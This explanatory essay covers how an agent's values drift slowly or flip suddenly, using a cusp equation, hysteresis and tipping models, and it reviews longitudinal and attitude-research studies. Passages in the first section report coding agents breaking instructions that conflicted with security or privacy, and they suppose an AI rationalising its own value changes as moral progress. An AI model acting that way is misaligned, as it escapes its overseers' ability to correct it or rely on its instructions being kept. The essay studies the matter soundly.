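# How an agent's values change: slow shifts, sudden flips and what can be done about them

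## What is value drift, and how can a small push cause either a slow shift or a sudden flip?

Value drift is a change in an agent's values that nobody, including the agent, intended. The agent can be a person, an organisation or an artificial system such as a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text. Suppose a graduate joins an oil company to reform it from within, and fifteen years later she sincerely defends it. Her values have drifted if neither she nor anyone else planned the change. AI safety researchers use the term for a related worry that an AI system that starts with acceptable values may not keep them as it continues to learn, work and deal with people.

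An agent's values usually change through many small influences, which can cause either a slow shift or a sudden flip. In a slow shift, each influence moves the values a little, and the change stays in proportion to its cause. In a sudden flip, the values hardly move for a long while, until one more small influence carries them from one stable set to another, where they stay even after the influence has gone. The difference matters to anyone monitoring an agent, because a slow shift is visible as it happens, whereas an agent close to a flip can look almost the same as it always did. The mathematics of dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to a rule) describes the difference exactly, and one short equation covers most of what a reader needs.

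### What counts as value drift

A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. Observers can't see values directly, so they infer them from choices across many situations. A single choice shows very little. For example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change may be honest, or may have noticed the customer counting. If she also gives correct change to small children and tourists, honesty becomes the better explanation. A goal is a value aimed at a definite outcome, such as winning an election or getting a program to pass its tests.

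*Value Drift*, a short glossary entry by Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes drift as a change over time, often unintended, in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. The definition above is stricter because it requires the change to be unintended. Without that requirement, drift would include every change in values, even those that people work hard to bring about. The entry's human example is also a little unfortunate, because it describes experiences that change someone's beliefs, and people easily mistake a change of belief for drift.

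Suppose a nurse stops recommending a drug after a trial shows that it damages the liver. Her behaviour has changed, but she still wants her patients to get well. One way to tell a change in belief from a change in values is to ask what she would do if the trial turned out to be wrong. If she would go back to recommending the drug, only her belief had changed. An experimenter can approximate this test by stating the facts in the question and asking for a choice between outcomes. The test is imperfect because new beliefs bring new habits and new company, which can in turn change values.

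A goal that the agent learned wrongly from the start can also be mistaken for drift. Suppose that developers train a program to collect a coin in a video game, and that during training the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The program may learn to run to the right instead of learning to collect the coin. When the developers later move the coin, the program runs straight past it, and an onlooker could wrongly conclude that its goal has changed. Drift is measured against the agent's own earlier values, while a wrongly learned goal is measured against what the designers intended. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) keeps these baselines separate. In the study, language models played simulated people with assigned values. Each simulated person was scored on how faithfully it expressed those values, and on how far its position over the whole history of conversations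 had moved from its position in the first two. On a strict scoring, between 1.9% and 6.4% of the simulated people drifted, depending on the model. Comparing the final positions only with the assigned values would have counted early unfaithfulness as drift.

The same confusion arises when an agent gets better at pursuing the goal it already had. A commenter on *value drift threat models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises for it. As the agent becomes more capable, it seems from the outside to care less and less about the intended target, although from its own point of view its goal hasn't changed.

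For this reason the phrase "goal drift" needs some care. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses it for a change in an AI system's goals themselves, but other writers use it for behaviour. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways in which people's dealings with AI agents go wrong, applies it to an agent that keeps working toward its given objective while its decisions move away from that objective, so that the gap appears only in the accumulated results. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software on their own, readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, and tended to resist pressure in the opposite direction. Violations tended to become more frequent over time. That looks like drift, yet the simplest reading of the asymmetry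 is that the models' values stayed roughly where they were and the instructions gave way. (One model did move away from privacy under pressure, so this reading does not fit every case.)

Deliberate, endorsed change is also different from drift. A man who decides he is too impatient and spends a year practising patience has changed his values on purpose. Designers can build such change into a machine. For agents whose aims develop during their lifetime, *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* proposes that designers supply a higher-level function to guide those aims to an equilibrium compatible with human values. Change along that intended path would not be drift.

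It is hard to decide whose endorsement of a change counts, and when. An agent whose values have changed will generally approve of the new ones. *value drift threat models* raises the possibility that an AI system would notice its values changing and call the process correct moral reasoning, much as people today regard the change from accepting slavery to abhorring it. Approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that a change was not drift. It seems better to ask whether the agent chose the direction beforehand and could have stopped or turned back along the way. Some cases are still awkward. An engineer may agree to a slightly smaller safety margin every year, endorse each reduction, and after twenty years have a margin she would have rejected outright at the beginning. Nobody intended the total reduction, so it counts as drift here, even though every step was deliberate. Calling a change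 drift does not imply that it was bad, since some drift is for the better.

### Attractors, basins and tipping

Consider an auditor who is paid by the companies whose accounts she checks. Her state is how strict or lenient she is at a given moment. Suppose she is strict, lets one dubious entry pass because she is tired, feels bad about it and is more careful the following week. Strictness is then an attractor, a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up at that attractor.

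An agent's changing values can be pictured as a ball moving through thick syrup over hilly ground. The ball has no momentum, so it creeps downhill and stops at the bottom of whichever valley it is in. The valley bottom is the attractor, and the slopes leading down to it are the basin. A ridge separates one valley from the next.

The ground itself can also change. A control parameter is an outside condition that changes slowly and shapes which attractors exist. For the auditor, it might be how much her clients press her for favourable reports. As that pressure grows, the ground tilts. The strict valley moves a little and becomes shallower, and she moves with it. At a critical tilt the valley can disappear, and the ball rolls into the next one. Such a change in the number or stability of attractors is called a bifurcation. If the clients then relax a little, the old valley reappears, but the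 ball is no longer in it. Undoing the last small influence does not undo the flip, because the flip back happens at a different threshold. This property is called hysteresis. Galileo Unbound's *Biased Double-well Potential* points out that magnetic memory depends on the hysteresis of small magnetic regions, which is why a disk keeps its data after the writing field has gone.

### One equation for the shift and the flip

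All of this fits into a single equation:

dx/dt = h + r·x − x³

Here x is the agent's position between two values, which in the auditor's case are strictness on the negative side and leniency on the positive side. The speed at which x changes is dx/dt, and h is a steady pressure towards the positive side. The number r measures how far the agent's commitments reinforce one another. When r is positive, each step away from the middle strengthens the tendency to go further. A strict auditor, for example, gains a name for strictness, attracts clients who want it and comes to see herself as that kind of person. When r is negative, the agent's position pulls it back towards the middle. The last term, −x³, is tiny near the middle and very strong far from it, so it keeps x bounded. The agent comes to rest where the three terms add up to zero, and that point is an attractor if the agent returns to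 it after a small push.

This equation is less arbitrary than it may look. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) states a theorem about smooth systems in which three resting states merge into one. Near the merging point, and under some technical conditions, any such system behaves like this equation or its time-reversed version after a change of coordinates. The system may have many variables, provided that only one direction of movement loses its stability at that point. Whether a person or a language model meets the theorem's conditions is an empirical question.

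With r = −1, there is only one attractor, whatever the value of h. When h = 0, it is at x = 0. The slow shift happens as h rises to 0.385, which moves the attractor smoothly to about x = 0.34. Lowering h again brings it back by the same path.

With r = 1 and h = 0 there are two attractors, at −1 (strict) and 1 (lenient), with a ridge between them at 0. If the auditor starts at −1 and the pressure h rises slowly, she moves only gradually, reaching about −0.58 when h ≈ 0.385. At that point the strict attractor meets the ridge and both disappear, so she moves to the only remaining attractor, at about 1.15. She stays on the lenient side even if the pressure then drops back to zero. To bring her back, h has to fall below −0.385, which means pressure towards strictness as strong as the pressure that made her lenient. If clients can stop asking for favours but nothing ever pushes her towards strictness,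 the flip is permanent.

The table gives an agent's resting position at several levels of pressure. The first column of positions is for a weakly committed agent. The other two are for a strongly committed agent, one for when the pressure has risen to that level and one for when it has fallen to it.

| Pressure h | x with r = −1 | x with r = 1, h rising from −0.4 | x with r = 1, h falling from 0.4 |
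|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.36 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −0.28 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| −0.2 | −0.19 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As the pressure h rises from 0 to 0.3, the strongly committed agent changes by only 0.21, while the weakly committed one changes by 0.28. Judged by that change, strong commitment looks safer until it fails.

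Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov show that, for positive r, the thresholds lie at h = ±(2/(3√3))·r^(3/2), which is ±0.136 at r = 0.5, ±0.385 at r = 1 and ±1.089 at r = 2. So commitments that reinforce one another more strongly withstand more pressure, but when they do flip, they jump further and are harder to bring back.

A change in r can also cause a flip while the pressure stays constant. Shocklab's *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes*, course notes on the same equation, holds h at 1 and lowers r from 3. The attractor on the negative side moves inwards and vanishes when r reaches about 1.9, and x jumps to the positive side. Raising r again does not bring x back. In the auditor's case, constant pressure would have done nothing while her colleagues and reputation supported her, then succeeded once that support weakened. Rebuilding the support afterwards would only entrench her in her new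 position, because r reinforces whichever side she is on.

A flip is sudden in the sense that a small increase in pressure sets it off, but it can take a long time to happen. Just beyond the threshold, the ground is almost flat where the valley used to be, so the state crosses it very slowly. At h = 0.395, for instance, x needs about 24 units of model time to get clear of its old position, whereas at h = 0 a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in half a unit. (Recovery also slows as the threshold comes near, an effect known as critical slowing down.) An agent can therefore look much as it did before when the present pressure is already enough to carry it all the way through the flip.

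Not every bifurcation produces a flip. If h stays at zero and r rises slowly from −1 through 0, the single attractor splits into two that lie very close together, at ±0.2 when r = 0.04, and the agent slides gradually to one side or the other. This is a "safe" bifurcation, in which a nearby attractor replaces the lost one. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on abrupt changes in the climate, cites the distinction between these and "dangerous" bifurcations, in which the system goes somewhere unrelated to where it was.

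### Three routes to a flip

The flip discussed so far happened because an attractor disappeared. Ashwin and colleagues describe two other routes, random disturbance and rapid change, and stress that any of the three can cause tipping, alone or combined with the others.

Random disturbance can carry the state over the ridge while both valleys still exist. For the auditor, this would be a run of bad weeks, a flattering client and a lost assistant, all in the same month. The higher the ridge is above the valley floor, the less likely a crossing becomes. This height difference, the barrier, can be calculated from the landscape behind the equation, V = −h·x − r·x²/2 + x⁴/4. With r = 1, the barrier is 0.25 at h = 0 and only about 0.007 at h = 0.35.

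Lowering the barrier greatly shortens the average wait, because for weak noise the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. With random disturbance of strength 0.2 (the size of the typical random movement over one unit of time) and no pressure, the state takes more than a million units of time on average to cross. A pressure of 0.35, still short of the threshold, reduces the average to roughly twenty. At that pressure, the barrier to returning from the lenient side is about 0.69, a hundred times as high as the barrier to reaching it, so the flips are almost entirely towards the lenient side. In practice, a noisy agent will flip some way before the pressure reaches the threshold, at a moment nobody can predict exactly, and identical agents under identical pressure will flip at different times.

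With rapid change, conditions move faster than the state can follow. In the present equation, this requires the whole landscape to move. A quick rise in h is not enough, because an agent that starts at −1 stays on its own side of the ridge as long as h remains below 0.385, however abruptly the pressure arrives. Suppose that nobody presses the auditor to be lenient (h = 0), but the profession tightens its rules every month, so the position that counts as strict keeps shifting further to the negative side. She adapts with a lag, which stays small if the rules move slowly. If they keep moving faster than 0.385 per unit of time, she falls so far behind that the ridge passes her, even though her old attractor, the strict valley, still exists. Relative to the current rules, she is now in the lenient valley, which pulls her along from then on.

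The critical speed is also 0.385 because, measured from a point that moves with the landscape, a steady slide enters the equation exactly where the pressure h does. Ashwin and colleagues similarly observe of their own examples that, under steady movement, failure to keep up becomes an ordinary bifurcation in moving coordinates, while unsteady movement allows no such simple reduction. They also warn against estimating the critical speed from the formula for small lags, in which the lag equals the speed of the landscape divided by the rate of recovery. The auditor's recovery rate at −1 is 2 and the ridge is one unit away, so the formula gives a critical speed of 2, about five times too high. It ignores the weakening of the pull back towards the attractor as she falls behind.

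Anyone who watches only the level of pressure will therefore miss two causes of a flip. An agent well below the threshold can still flip because its surroundings are erratic or because they change too fast.

A random walk has no landscape, only random disturbances that add up, with nothing to pull the state back. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. With disturbances of strength 0.1, it is about 1 after 100 units of time and about 10 after 10,000. Under the same disturbances, an agent at the attractor x = −1 would stay within about 0.05 of that position most of the time, as long as it did not cross the ridge. A random walk can take values far from where they started without any pressure in a particular direction. It has no threshold to cross, so it cannot flip, and it differs from a slow shift because easing off the influences does not bring the values back.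 To identify a random walk, it helps to check whether the state stays where a single disturbance leaves it, and whether a group of agents that started out identical spreads steadily further apart.

### What x, h and r have to stand for

The equation shows that the same mechanism can produce either a slow shift or a sudden flip, and which quantities would determine which one occurs. It isn't evidence that any real agent works this way. Anyone who applies it has to specify what x, h and r stand for in that system and how to measure them.

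Scientists have skipped that step before. In the 1970s catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics this kind of model comes from, became fashionable in the social sciences. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) took a well-known model of the outbreak of war as their main example and objected that many such models only restate that discontinuities exist. The objection is strong because anyone can fit a folded surface to a sudden event after it has happened.

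Later psychologists tried to answer this criticism with tests. *Sudden transitions in attitudes* lists "catastrophe flags", each tied to a specific hypothesis about how attitudes change, and gives a statistical method for fitting the model to data. It reports support for the model in large data sets on political attitudes, with involvement and information as the two controls. It also reports that involvement might itself be correlated with the attitude, which makes it harder to separate the attitude from the conditions that shape it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Epilogue*, the last chapter of a modelling textbook, maintains that flags and statistical fitting together answer the main criticisms. They do answer the charge that the models are untestable, but each new application still has to pass the tests.

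Hysteresis is probably the most informative of the flags. A smooth change can look just like a flip if it is steep and the measurements are far enough apart, or if it is scored only as pass or fail. To tell the difference, an experimenter can raise the pressure and then lower it again. If the jump happens at the same pressure in both directions, there is no sign of two attractors. Two attractors become a serious explanation if the jumps happen at different pressures and the gap remains when the pressure is changed more slowly.

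Research on opinions gives the clearest existing interpretation of x, h and r. *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020) models a person's attitude as a network of elements that influence one another, and approximates the network's behaviour with the same folded surface. Its simulated people change their minds gradually or in jumps, depending on how much attention they pay to the issue. In *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023), x is the opinion, h is the influence of other people, and r is attention, measured from a critical level. Opinion follows influence smoothly when attention is below that level and shows hysteresis when attention is above it. These are properties of models, and an opinion about one issue is narrower than a value that applies across many situations.

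The term r is the hardest to measure. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, come close to giving it a measurable meaning. They treat an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that affect one another, and test whether densely connected networks correspond to attitudes that last and influence what people do. For a language model, x could be the balance of its answers on a fixed set of moral choices, and h could be the share of bad examples in its further training. It is much less clear what to measure for r, and until somebody measures it, a jump in the answers is not enough to show that the model had two stable sets of values.

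## Do people's values change gradually or suddenly?

People's values seem to change both gradually and suddenly, but the evidence for gradual change is much better. Researchers have followed adults for a decade or more and found that their values mostly changed slowly. The evidence for sudden change comes from people describing their own transformation afterwards, and from surveys of political attitudes, which are narrower than values.

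### Gradual and sudden conversion

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, William James (1902) treated religious conversion as a subject for psychology. He defined it in Lecture IX as the process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religious realities.

James borrowed two types of conversion from the psychologist Edwin Starbuck. In the volitional type, people build new moral and spiritual habits piece by piece. The change is usually gradual, although James noticed that it seems to go much faster at critical points. In conversion by self-surrender, people try to change, fail, give up, and then find that they have changed anyway. James compared this to trying and failing to remember a name, then having it come to mind half an hour later while thinking about something else. He concluded that the effort had started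 a hidden process that continued after the effort stopped.

He also suggested that, in the hidden process, experience might slowly alter a person's ideas and weaken their old arrangement until only habit keeps it in place. Some shock then breaks it up, and the ideas settle into a new arrangement that lasts. This closely resembles a flip in dynamical systems theory, in which conditions change slowly with little visible movement until a small trigger moves the system to a new stable state.

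It is still only an analogy, because James could not measure the weakening and relied on what converts said about themselves. When a convert remembered no preparation, he could always suppose it had happened unconsciously, so no convert's story could count against his explanation. Measurements taken before the conversion could have tested it, but nobody had made any.

### Deciding to become someone else

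Religious converts often feel that the change in their values happened to them. But people also choose to do things they know will change their values, such as having a child or emigrating, and philosophers have asked whether such choices can be rational.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Big Decisions* suggests that decision theory covers only middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's laws work for middle-sized objects but fail for the very small and the very large. Choosing between two identical tins of soup is too small a decision, since there is no reason to prefer either. A big decision changes the person who makes it, so that person no longer has the preferences that were supposed to guide the choice.

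Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, from the mid-1980s, distinguishes opting from converting and drifting. People opt when they knowingly take a step that will transform them and that they can't take back. They convert when the transformation comes over them abruptly. They drift when they make one small decision after another and only later see that the decisions have added up to a different life.

Drifting in her sense is close to value drift, since nobody intends the overall change. But it describes how a person makes decisions, not how quickly their values change. Someone who only makes small decisions can still reach a point where their values change suddenly. For example, a junior politician who does slightly bigger favours for a donor each year may stay uneasy about it for a decade, then within a few months come to despise colleagues who refuse.

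L. A. Paul popularized the problem of opting under the name "transformative choice". According to an essay from Oxford University Press (2021), she argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons for such choices, at least on some common assumptions that standard decision theory shares. Under that theory, people should multiply how much they value each possible outcome by how likely it is, then choose the option with the highest total. This calculation requires one fixed set of values.

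Suppose that a woman rates her present life at 10 and life as an adoptive parent at 6. If she adopts, her values will change, and she will rate life as a parent at 14 and her old life at 7. By her present values, she should not adopt, but whichever she chooses, she will prefer the life she ends up with. Oxford University Press asks whether her present values should count, or those of her possible future selves, or some compromise between them. It is unclear how to work out such a compromise.

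Agnes Callard replied in *Aspiration* (2018) that this picture leaves out most of the process, because people usually acquire new values gradually. Her example is a student who signs up for a music appreciation class. The student can't yet hear what is so good about the music, but she goes partly because she suspects there is more in it than she can hear. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person doesn't fully have yet. On Callard's view, the woman in the adoption example probably spent years looking after other people's children and imagining her own, so she already has some of a parent's values by the time she decides.

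Callard is probably right about vocations and acquired tastes. Her account fits less well when someone had no wish to change, as with a soldier who comes home a pacifist. Gradual effort also doesn't imply that the values themselves change gradually. The student might attend for two months before suddenly hearing something special one evening. James's critical points are another example of this.

### What happens to values over twelve years

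To find out how values usually change, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly. Most use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework, which arranges ten types of value in a circle. Neighbouring types, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, and types on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement opposite concern for others.

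*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020, and measured nine of the value types seven times. The average correlation between how a person ranked the nine values by importance in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.61, where 1 means the order was the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The average was highest among baby boomers (0.64) and lowest among millennials (0.48), the youngest group.

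They also checked whether people who cared more than others about a given value in one year still did so later. By this measure, people's values are a good deal more stable than the raw figures suggest. The average correlation over the twelve years was 0.44, but the correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and the correlations over three years were about the same. If real change had caused the one-year figure and had continued at the same rate, almost no correlation would have been left by 2020. So most of the shortfall from 1 must come from measurement error and passing moods, which are about as large after one year as after three. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly removes their effect and gives a correlation of about 0.83 for the remaining eleven years.

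The changes that did occur were mostly among the young. In 2008, millennials rated stimulation, the wish for excitement and novelty, 0.98 points higher than the "silent generation", born before the Second World War. The scale measures each value against the person's own average. The gap then narrowed by 0.054 points a year, or about two-thirds in total over twelve years. The gap for hedonism was 0.55 points and hardly changed. Growing older thus seems to explain much of the difference between generations in stimulation, but little of the difference in hedonism.

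Studies this long are rare. Most others that follow the same adults cover between three months and three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and one that was representative of the population. It found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. The agreement between the two panels is useful because peace activists are not typical of the population.

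None of this rules out sudden change. Leijen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's measurements, with its own starting point and slope. If someone's values jumped in the spring of 2013 and were otherwise constant, their line would be steeper. The method can measure how much people changed and in which direction, but not whether the change was sudden.

Leijen and colleagues list studies of life events, including earthquakes, a terrorist attack, migration, university and parenthood, but most of these studies measured values only twice. Graduating students, for example, came to care more about conformity and security and less about pleasure and independence. Two measurements can't show whether such a change took a week or two years, or whether it will last.

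Anat Bardi, who co-wrote the Dutch study, and Robin Goodwin proposed in 2011 that events change values by two routes. On the automatic route, a new environment keeps bringing certain values to mind and rewarding them, and a person's priorities adapt without much thought. On the effortful route, the person notices a challenge to a value and thinks about it. Value drift mostly takes the automatic route, since nobody chooses the result. But a person can brood over a value for years or give it up in an afternoon, so we can't predict how fast a value will change from the route alone.

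### People who say they changed overnight

The best-known modern study of sudden change is *Quantum Change* (2001) by the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca. They interviewed 55 people who had responded to a request in a newspaper story for accounts of sudden and lasting personal transformation. Some described a powerful insight, and others a mystical experience. Miller and C'de Baca asked them to rank their current values and their values before the change, as they recalled them. Among the men, wealth ranked first before the change and spirituality ranked first afterwards.

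If the rankings are accurate, these people went through something like a flip between distant sets of values, and the new set held. But nobody had measured their values beforehand. They gave both rankings after the event, and people who believe they have been transformed have reason to remember their former selves as worse than they were. People also tend to remember a long process as a single moment. A man who grew tired of his business over five years may sincerely remember the evening he realized it. The sample also presumably leaves out people whose transformation had worn off after a month, because they would not have answered the newspaper.

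The interviews show that some people experience a change of values as sudden and permanent. They can't show how common this is, or whether the values themselves changed suddenly or people only suddenly noticed the change. The panel studies don't contradict the interviews, because the values of thirty of the 1,599 Dutch adults could easily have changed within a week with barely any effect on the averages.

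### When involved people change their minds

Psychologists have had more success with attitudes, which are easier to measure than values and change more often. *Sudden transitions in attitudes* tests a model in which involvement corresponds to r and information to h in the equation for slow shifts and sudden flips.

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems*, the psychologist Han van der Maas uses attitudes to abortion to explain the model. Information here means everything that inclines a person to one side, including religion, politics and personal experience. Someone who doesn't much care about the issue moves a little when given an argument, then goes back to not caring once the arguments stop. Someone who cares a great deal takes a position near one extreme. Arguments against that position have little visible effect until there are enough of them. Then the person changes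 sides and holds the new position just as firmly. If the information is evenly balanced, a highly involved person may swing between the two extremes.

Bending a business card illustrates both gradual and sudden change. A card held loosely bends under a sideways push and springs back. A card squeezed from top and bottom bows to one side and stays there until a hard enough sideways push snaps it across to the other. The squeeze corresponds to involvement and the sideways push to information, so in this analogy a person's values would shift gradually when involvement is low and suddenly when it is high.

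Several data sets fit this picture. In a survey from the 1940s, people rated their attitude to demobilisation from 0 to 6 and the strength of their feelings about it from 0 to 5. The attitude ratings formed a single hump in the middle among people with weak feelings, but two humps, one for each side, among people with strong feelings. When van der Maas fitted the model to these data, strength of feeling affected the split between the sides without favouring either, as it should if it plays the part of r.

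The 2003 study also used answers from 1,387 Dutch people to a political statement. According to R Documentation's *attitudes*, which describes this data set in a statistics package, agreement had five levels, a left-right scale stood for information, and twelve questions measured political involvement. The documentation also records that the fitting procedure worked properly only after many failed attempts with other starting values. This suggests that the data did not determine the answer very firmly, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

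*Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on a much larger scale, using five representative surveys from 79 countries, and found mixed results. As the model predicted, more involved people held more extreme attitudes. Its other predictions held for COVID-19 vaccines, but for general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either had no effect or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model. Van der Maas co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the model can't explain the failure. One possible reason is that a vaccine is a single issue with two obvious sides, whereas "left" and "right" each cover dozens of issues, and sudden changes on individual issues are hard to see once they are added together. If that is correct, the model should work even less well for values, which are broader still.

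All these surveys asked each person only once, so none of them recorded anyone changing sides. Two humps would appear if strongly involved people can settle only near the extremes. They would also appear if people had moved smoothly but quickly, and few happened to be in the middle on the day of the survey. People who tend to tick the end of every scale would add to the humps by giving extreme answers about both their attitude and the strength of their feelings. Van der Maas acknowledges that anecdotes of sudden changes in attitude are common, and that capturing one in repeated measurements is very hard.

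His chapter also explains why repeated measurements might not distinguish a flip from a fast smooth change. The two can produce exactly the same curve, and they differ in whether the intermediate positions are stable. Suppose recruiters for a political sect are drawing in a young man, and they stop increasing their pressure when he is halfway to full commitment. If his change is smooth, he stays about where he is, but if he is in the middle of a flip, he carries on to full commitment anyway.

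Psychologists have run tests of this kind on faster processes. In one experiment, participants had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words, and earned most when exactly 75% of their answers were right. If speed and accuracy traded off smoothly, they could have settled at a pace that gave 75%. Instead, they alternated between guessing and answering carefully, which suggests that there was no stable state in between. In another experiment, people watched pairs of lights that seemed to jump either vertically or horizontally. As the experimenters slowly changed the spacing of the lights, people's impression switched at a different spacing depending on the direction of the change, which is hysteresis. To rule out slow reporting as the cause, the experimenters had people answer only after each trial and varied how long the trials lasted. Both experiments demonstrate flips in people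 well, but they concern perception and performance over seconds or minutes. Nobody could ethically raise and lower the pressure on a person's values for years to find both thresholds.

### The quarrel over catastrophe theory

The attitude model belongs to catastrophe theory, which had a bad reputation long before anyone collected most of these data. The French mathematician René Thom had shown that a wide class of systems with up to four control variables can change abruptly in only seven basic ways. Christopher Zeeman then applied one of these, the cusp, which is also the form of the attitude model, to stock market crashes, aggression in dogs and much else. His applications became famous, and a backlash followed in 1977.

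Sussmann and Zahler complained that the applications made no real use of the mathematics, which they did not dispute. Thom's theorem describes what happens if a system is of the right kind, but a psychologist can't use it to determine whether aggression is such a system. Sussmann and Zahler considered the theorem uninformative for applied work, called the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, and thought simpler mathematical tools would do better. In a *Nature* article the year before, they had also objected that no one could tell whether data fitted a model, because its author could always move the fold to a more convenient place.

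The physicist Michael Berry answered the criticism in the same journal with *In support of catastrophe theory* (Berry, 1977). Van der Maas, to whom people still quote the criticism, has replied at greater length. He accepts that Zeeman's early applications used data superficially, but thinks catastrophe flags and statistical fitting have largely solved the problem. He also argues that the critics were inconsistent in calling the models both untestable and wrong, since a model must be testable to be shown wrong.

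That last reply is slightly hasty, because critics can fairly say that one model is wrong and another untestable, or that a model's defenders revised it each time it failed. Van der Maas concedes that psychologists tend to modify a theory as soon as a result contradicts it. But he seems to be right on the main point, that the model can be tested, since Hoffstadt and colleagues reported failures of it.

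In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, Rosser (2003) tells a similar story about economics. He agrees that the theory was hyped and sometimes misapplied, but argues that economists overreacted until no ambitious young researcher dared to mention it. He notes that its standing fell least among mathematicians, who had never been as excited about it.

The attitude model assumes the folded shape instead of deriving it from any process within a person, and this criticism has weakened less than others. Van der Maas calls such models phenomenological and admits that they explain less than models that start from a mechanism.

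### Why beliefs that support one another have two stable states

Network models of attitudes offer a possible mechanism. Dalege and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who both like Donald Trump and judge him charismatic, honest and competent. Alice's judgements are strongly connected to one another, while Bob's are only weakly connected. If Alice hears that Trump has lied, her belief that he is competent and charismatic pushes her back towards judging him honest. Bob can decide that Trump is dishonest without changing his other judgements.

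A simplified version of such a network shows where the two stable states come from. In this version, m is the average of a person's judgements, from −1 if all are negative to 1 if all are positive, K is the strength of the connections, and h is the information from outside. The connections and the outside information together push each judgement towards tanh(K·m + h), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The attitude settles where m = tanh(K·m + h).

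Suppose K is 0.5 for Bob. If steady good news keeps h at 0.4, his attitude settles at 0.61. When the news stops, his attitude fades to 0 because his judgements are too weakly connected to sustain one another.

With K at 1.5, Alice's attitude stays at 0.86 without any news. Steady bad news of strength −0.2 lowers it to 0.65, and it recovers when the bad news stops. If the news is slightly worse, at −0.25, she can no longer sustain a positive attitude, and hers falls to −0.93. When the bad news stops, her attitude rises only to −0.86. Her judgements support one another as firmly as before, but they are all negative, and it would take good news of strength 0.21 to make her attitude positive again.

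When information is balanced, there is only one resting point, in the middle, if K is below 1, and one on each side if K is above 1. When K is close to 1 and the information is weak, the rule becomes the equation for slow shifts and sudden flips, with K − 1 in place of r and a different scale for the cubic term. The folded surface then follows from how the judgements are connected and no longer has to be assumed.

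Values can support one another in the same way. A devout man's honesty, charity, daily habits and friendships may all rest on his faith and strengthen it in return. Doubts about any one of them have little effect, because the others still support it. If several fail together, however, the same connections make the rest fail too, which would look much like the collapse of James's building.

The model treats all connections as equally strong and all judgements as equally important, which nobody believes of real people. K is also hard to measure, because researchers usually estimate connections from the answers of many people. People who think a politician is honest may also tend to think he is competent, but it doesn't follow that changing one person's mind about his honesty would change their mind about his competence. To establish that, researchers would have to measure the same person many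 times, or change one judgement and watch the others.

### Smooth averages, abrupt individuals

A group's average can rise smoothly even if every person in it changes suddenly, as long as they change at different times, so gradual change in a population doesn't show that individuals change gradually.

Two hypothetical remote villages have ten inhabitants each. Everyone starts out putting loyalty to the village far above personal independence, which counts as 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new road then brings a little more outside influence every year. In the first village, everyone responds in proportion and moves up by 0.1 a year. In the second, each person stays at 0 until the influence reaches their personal threshold, then jumps to 1. The thresholds differ, so that one person jumps each year.

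| Year | First village | Second village | Average in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all ten at 0 | ten at 0 | 0 |
| 2 | all ten at 0.2 | eight at 0, two at 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | all ten at 0.5 | five at 0, five at 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | all ten at 0.8 | two at 0, eight at 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | all ten at 1 | ten at 1 | 1 |

A researcher who saw only the averages would draw the same straight line for both villages and conclude that values change gradually. The average in the second village is smooth only because the thresholds differ. Had they all been the same, everyone would have jumped in the same year. (The example also leaves out the villagers' influence on one another, which can make a whole group tip together.)

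If the road closed after five years, everyone in the first village would move back towards the old values as the outside influence faded. In the second village, the five who had jumped to the new values would keep them unless something pushed them back past a second threshold.

The smooth curves for each Dutch generation are averages of this kind, so they are compatible with either gradual or sudden change. The figures for individuals are a little more informative. Half of the people in the study by Leijen and colleagues had a correlation of 0.70 or more between their order of values in 2008 and in 2020. A quarter had less than 0.47, and the lowest value was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. So most people changed little and a minority changed a great deal. Rare flips would produce this pattern, but so would careless answers, or slow change that was faster in some people than in others.

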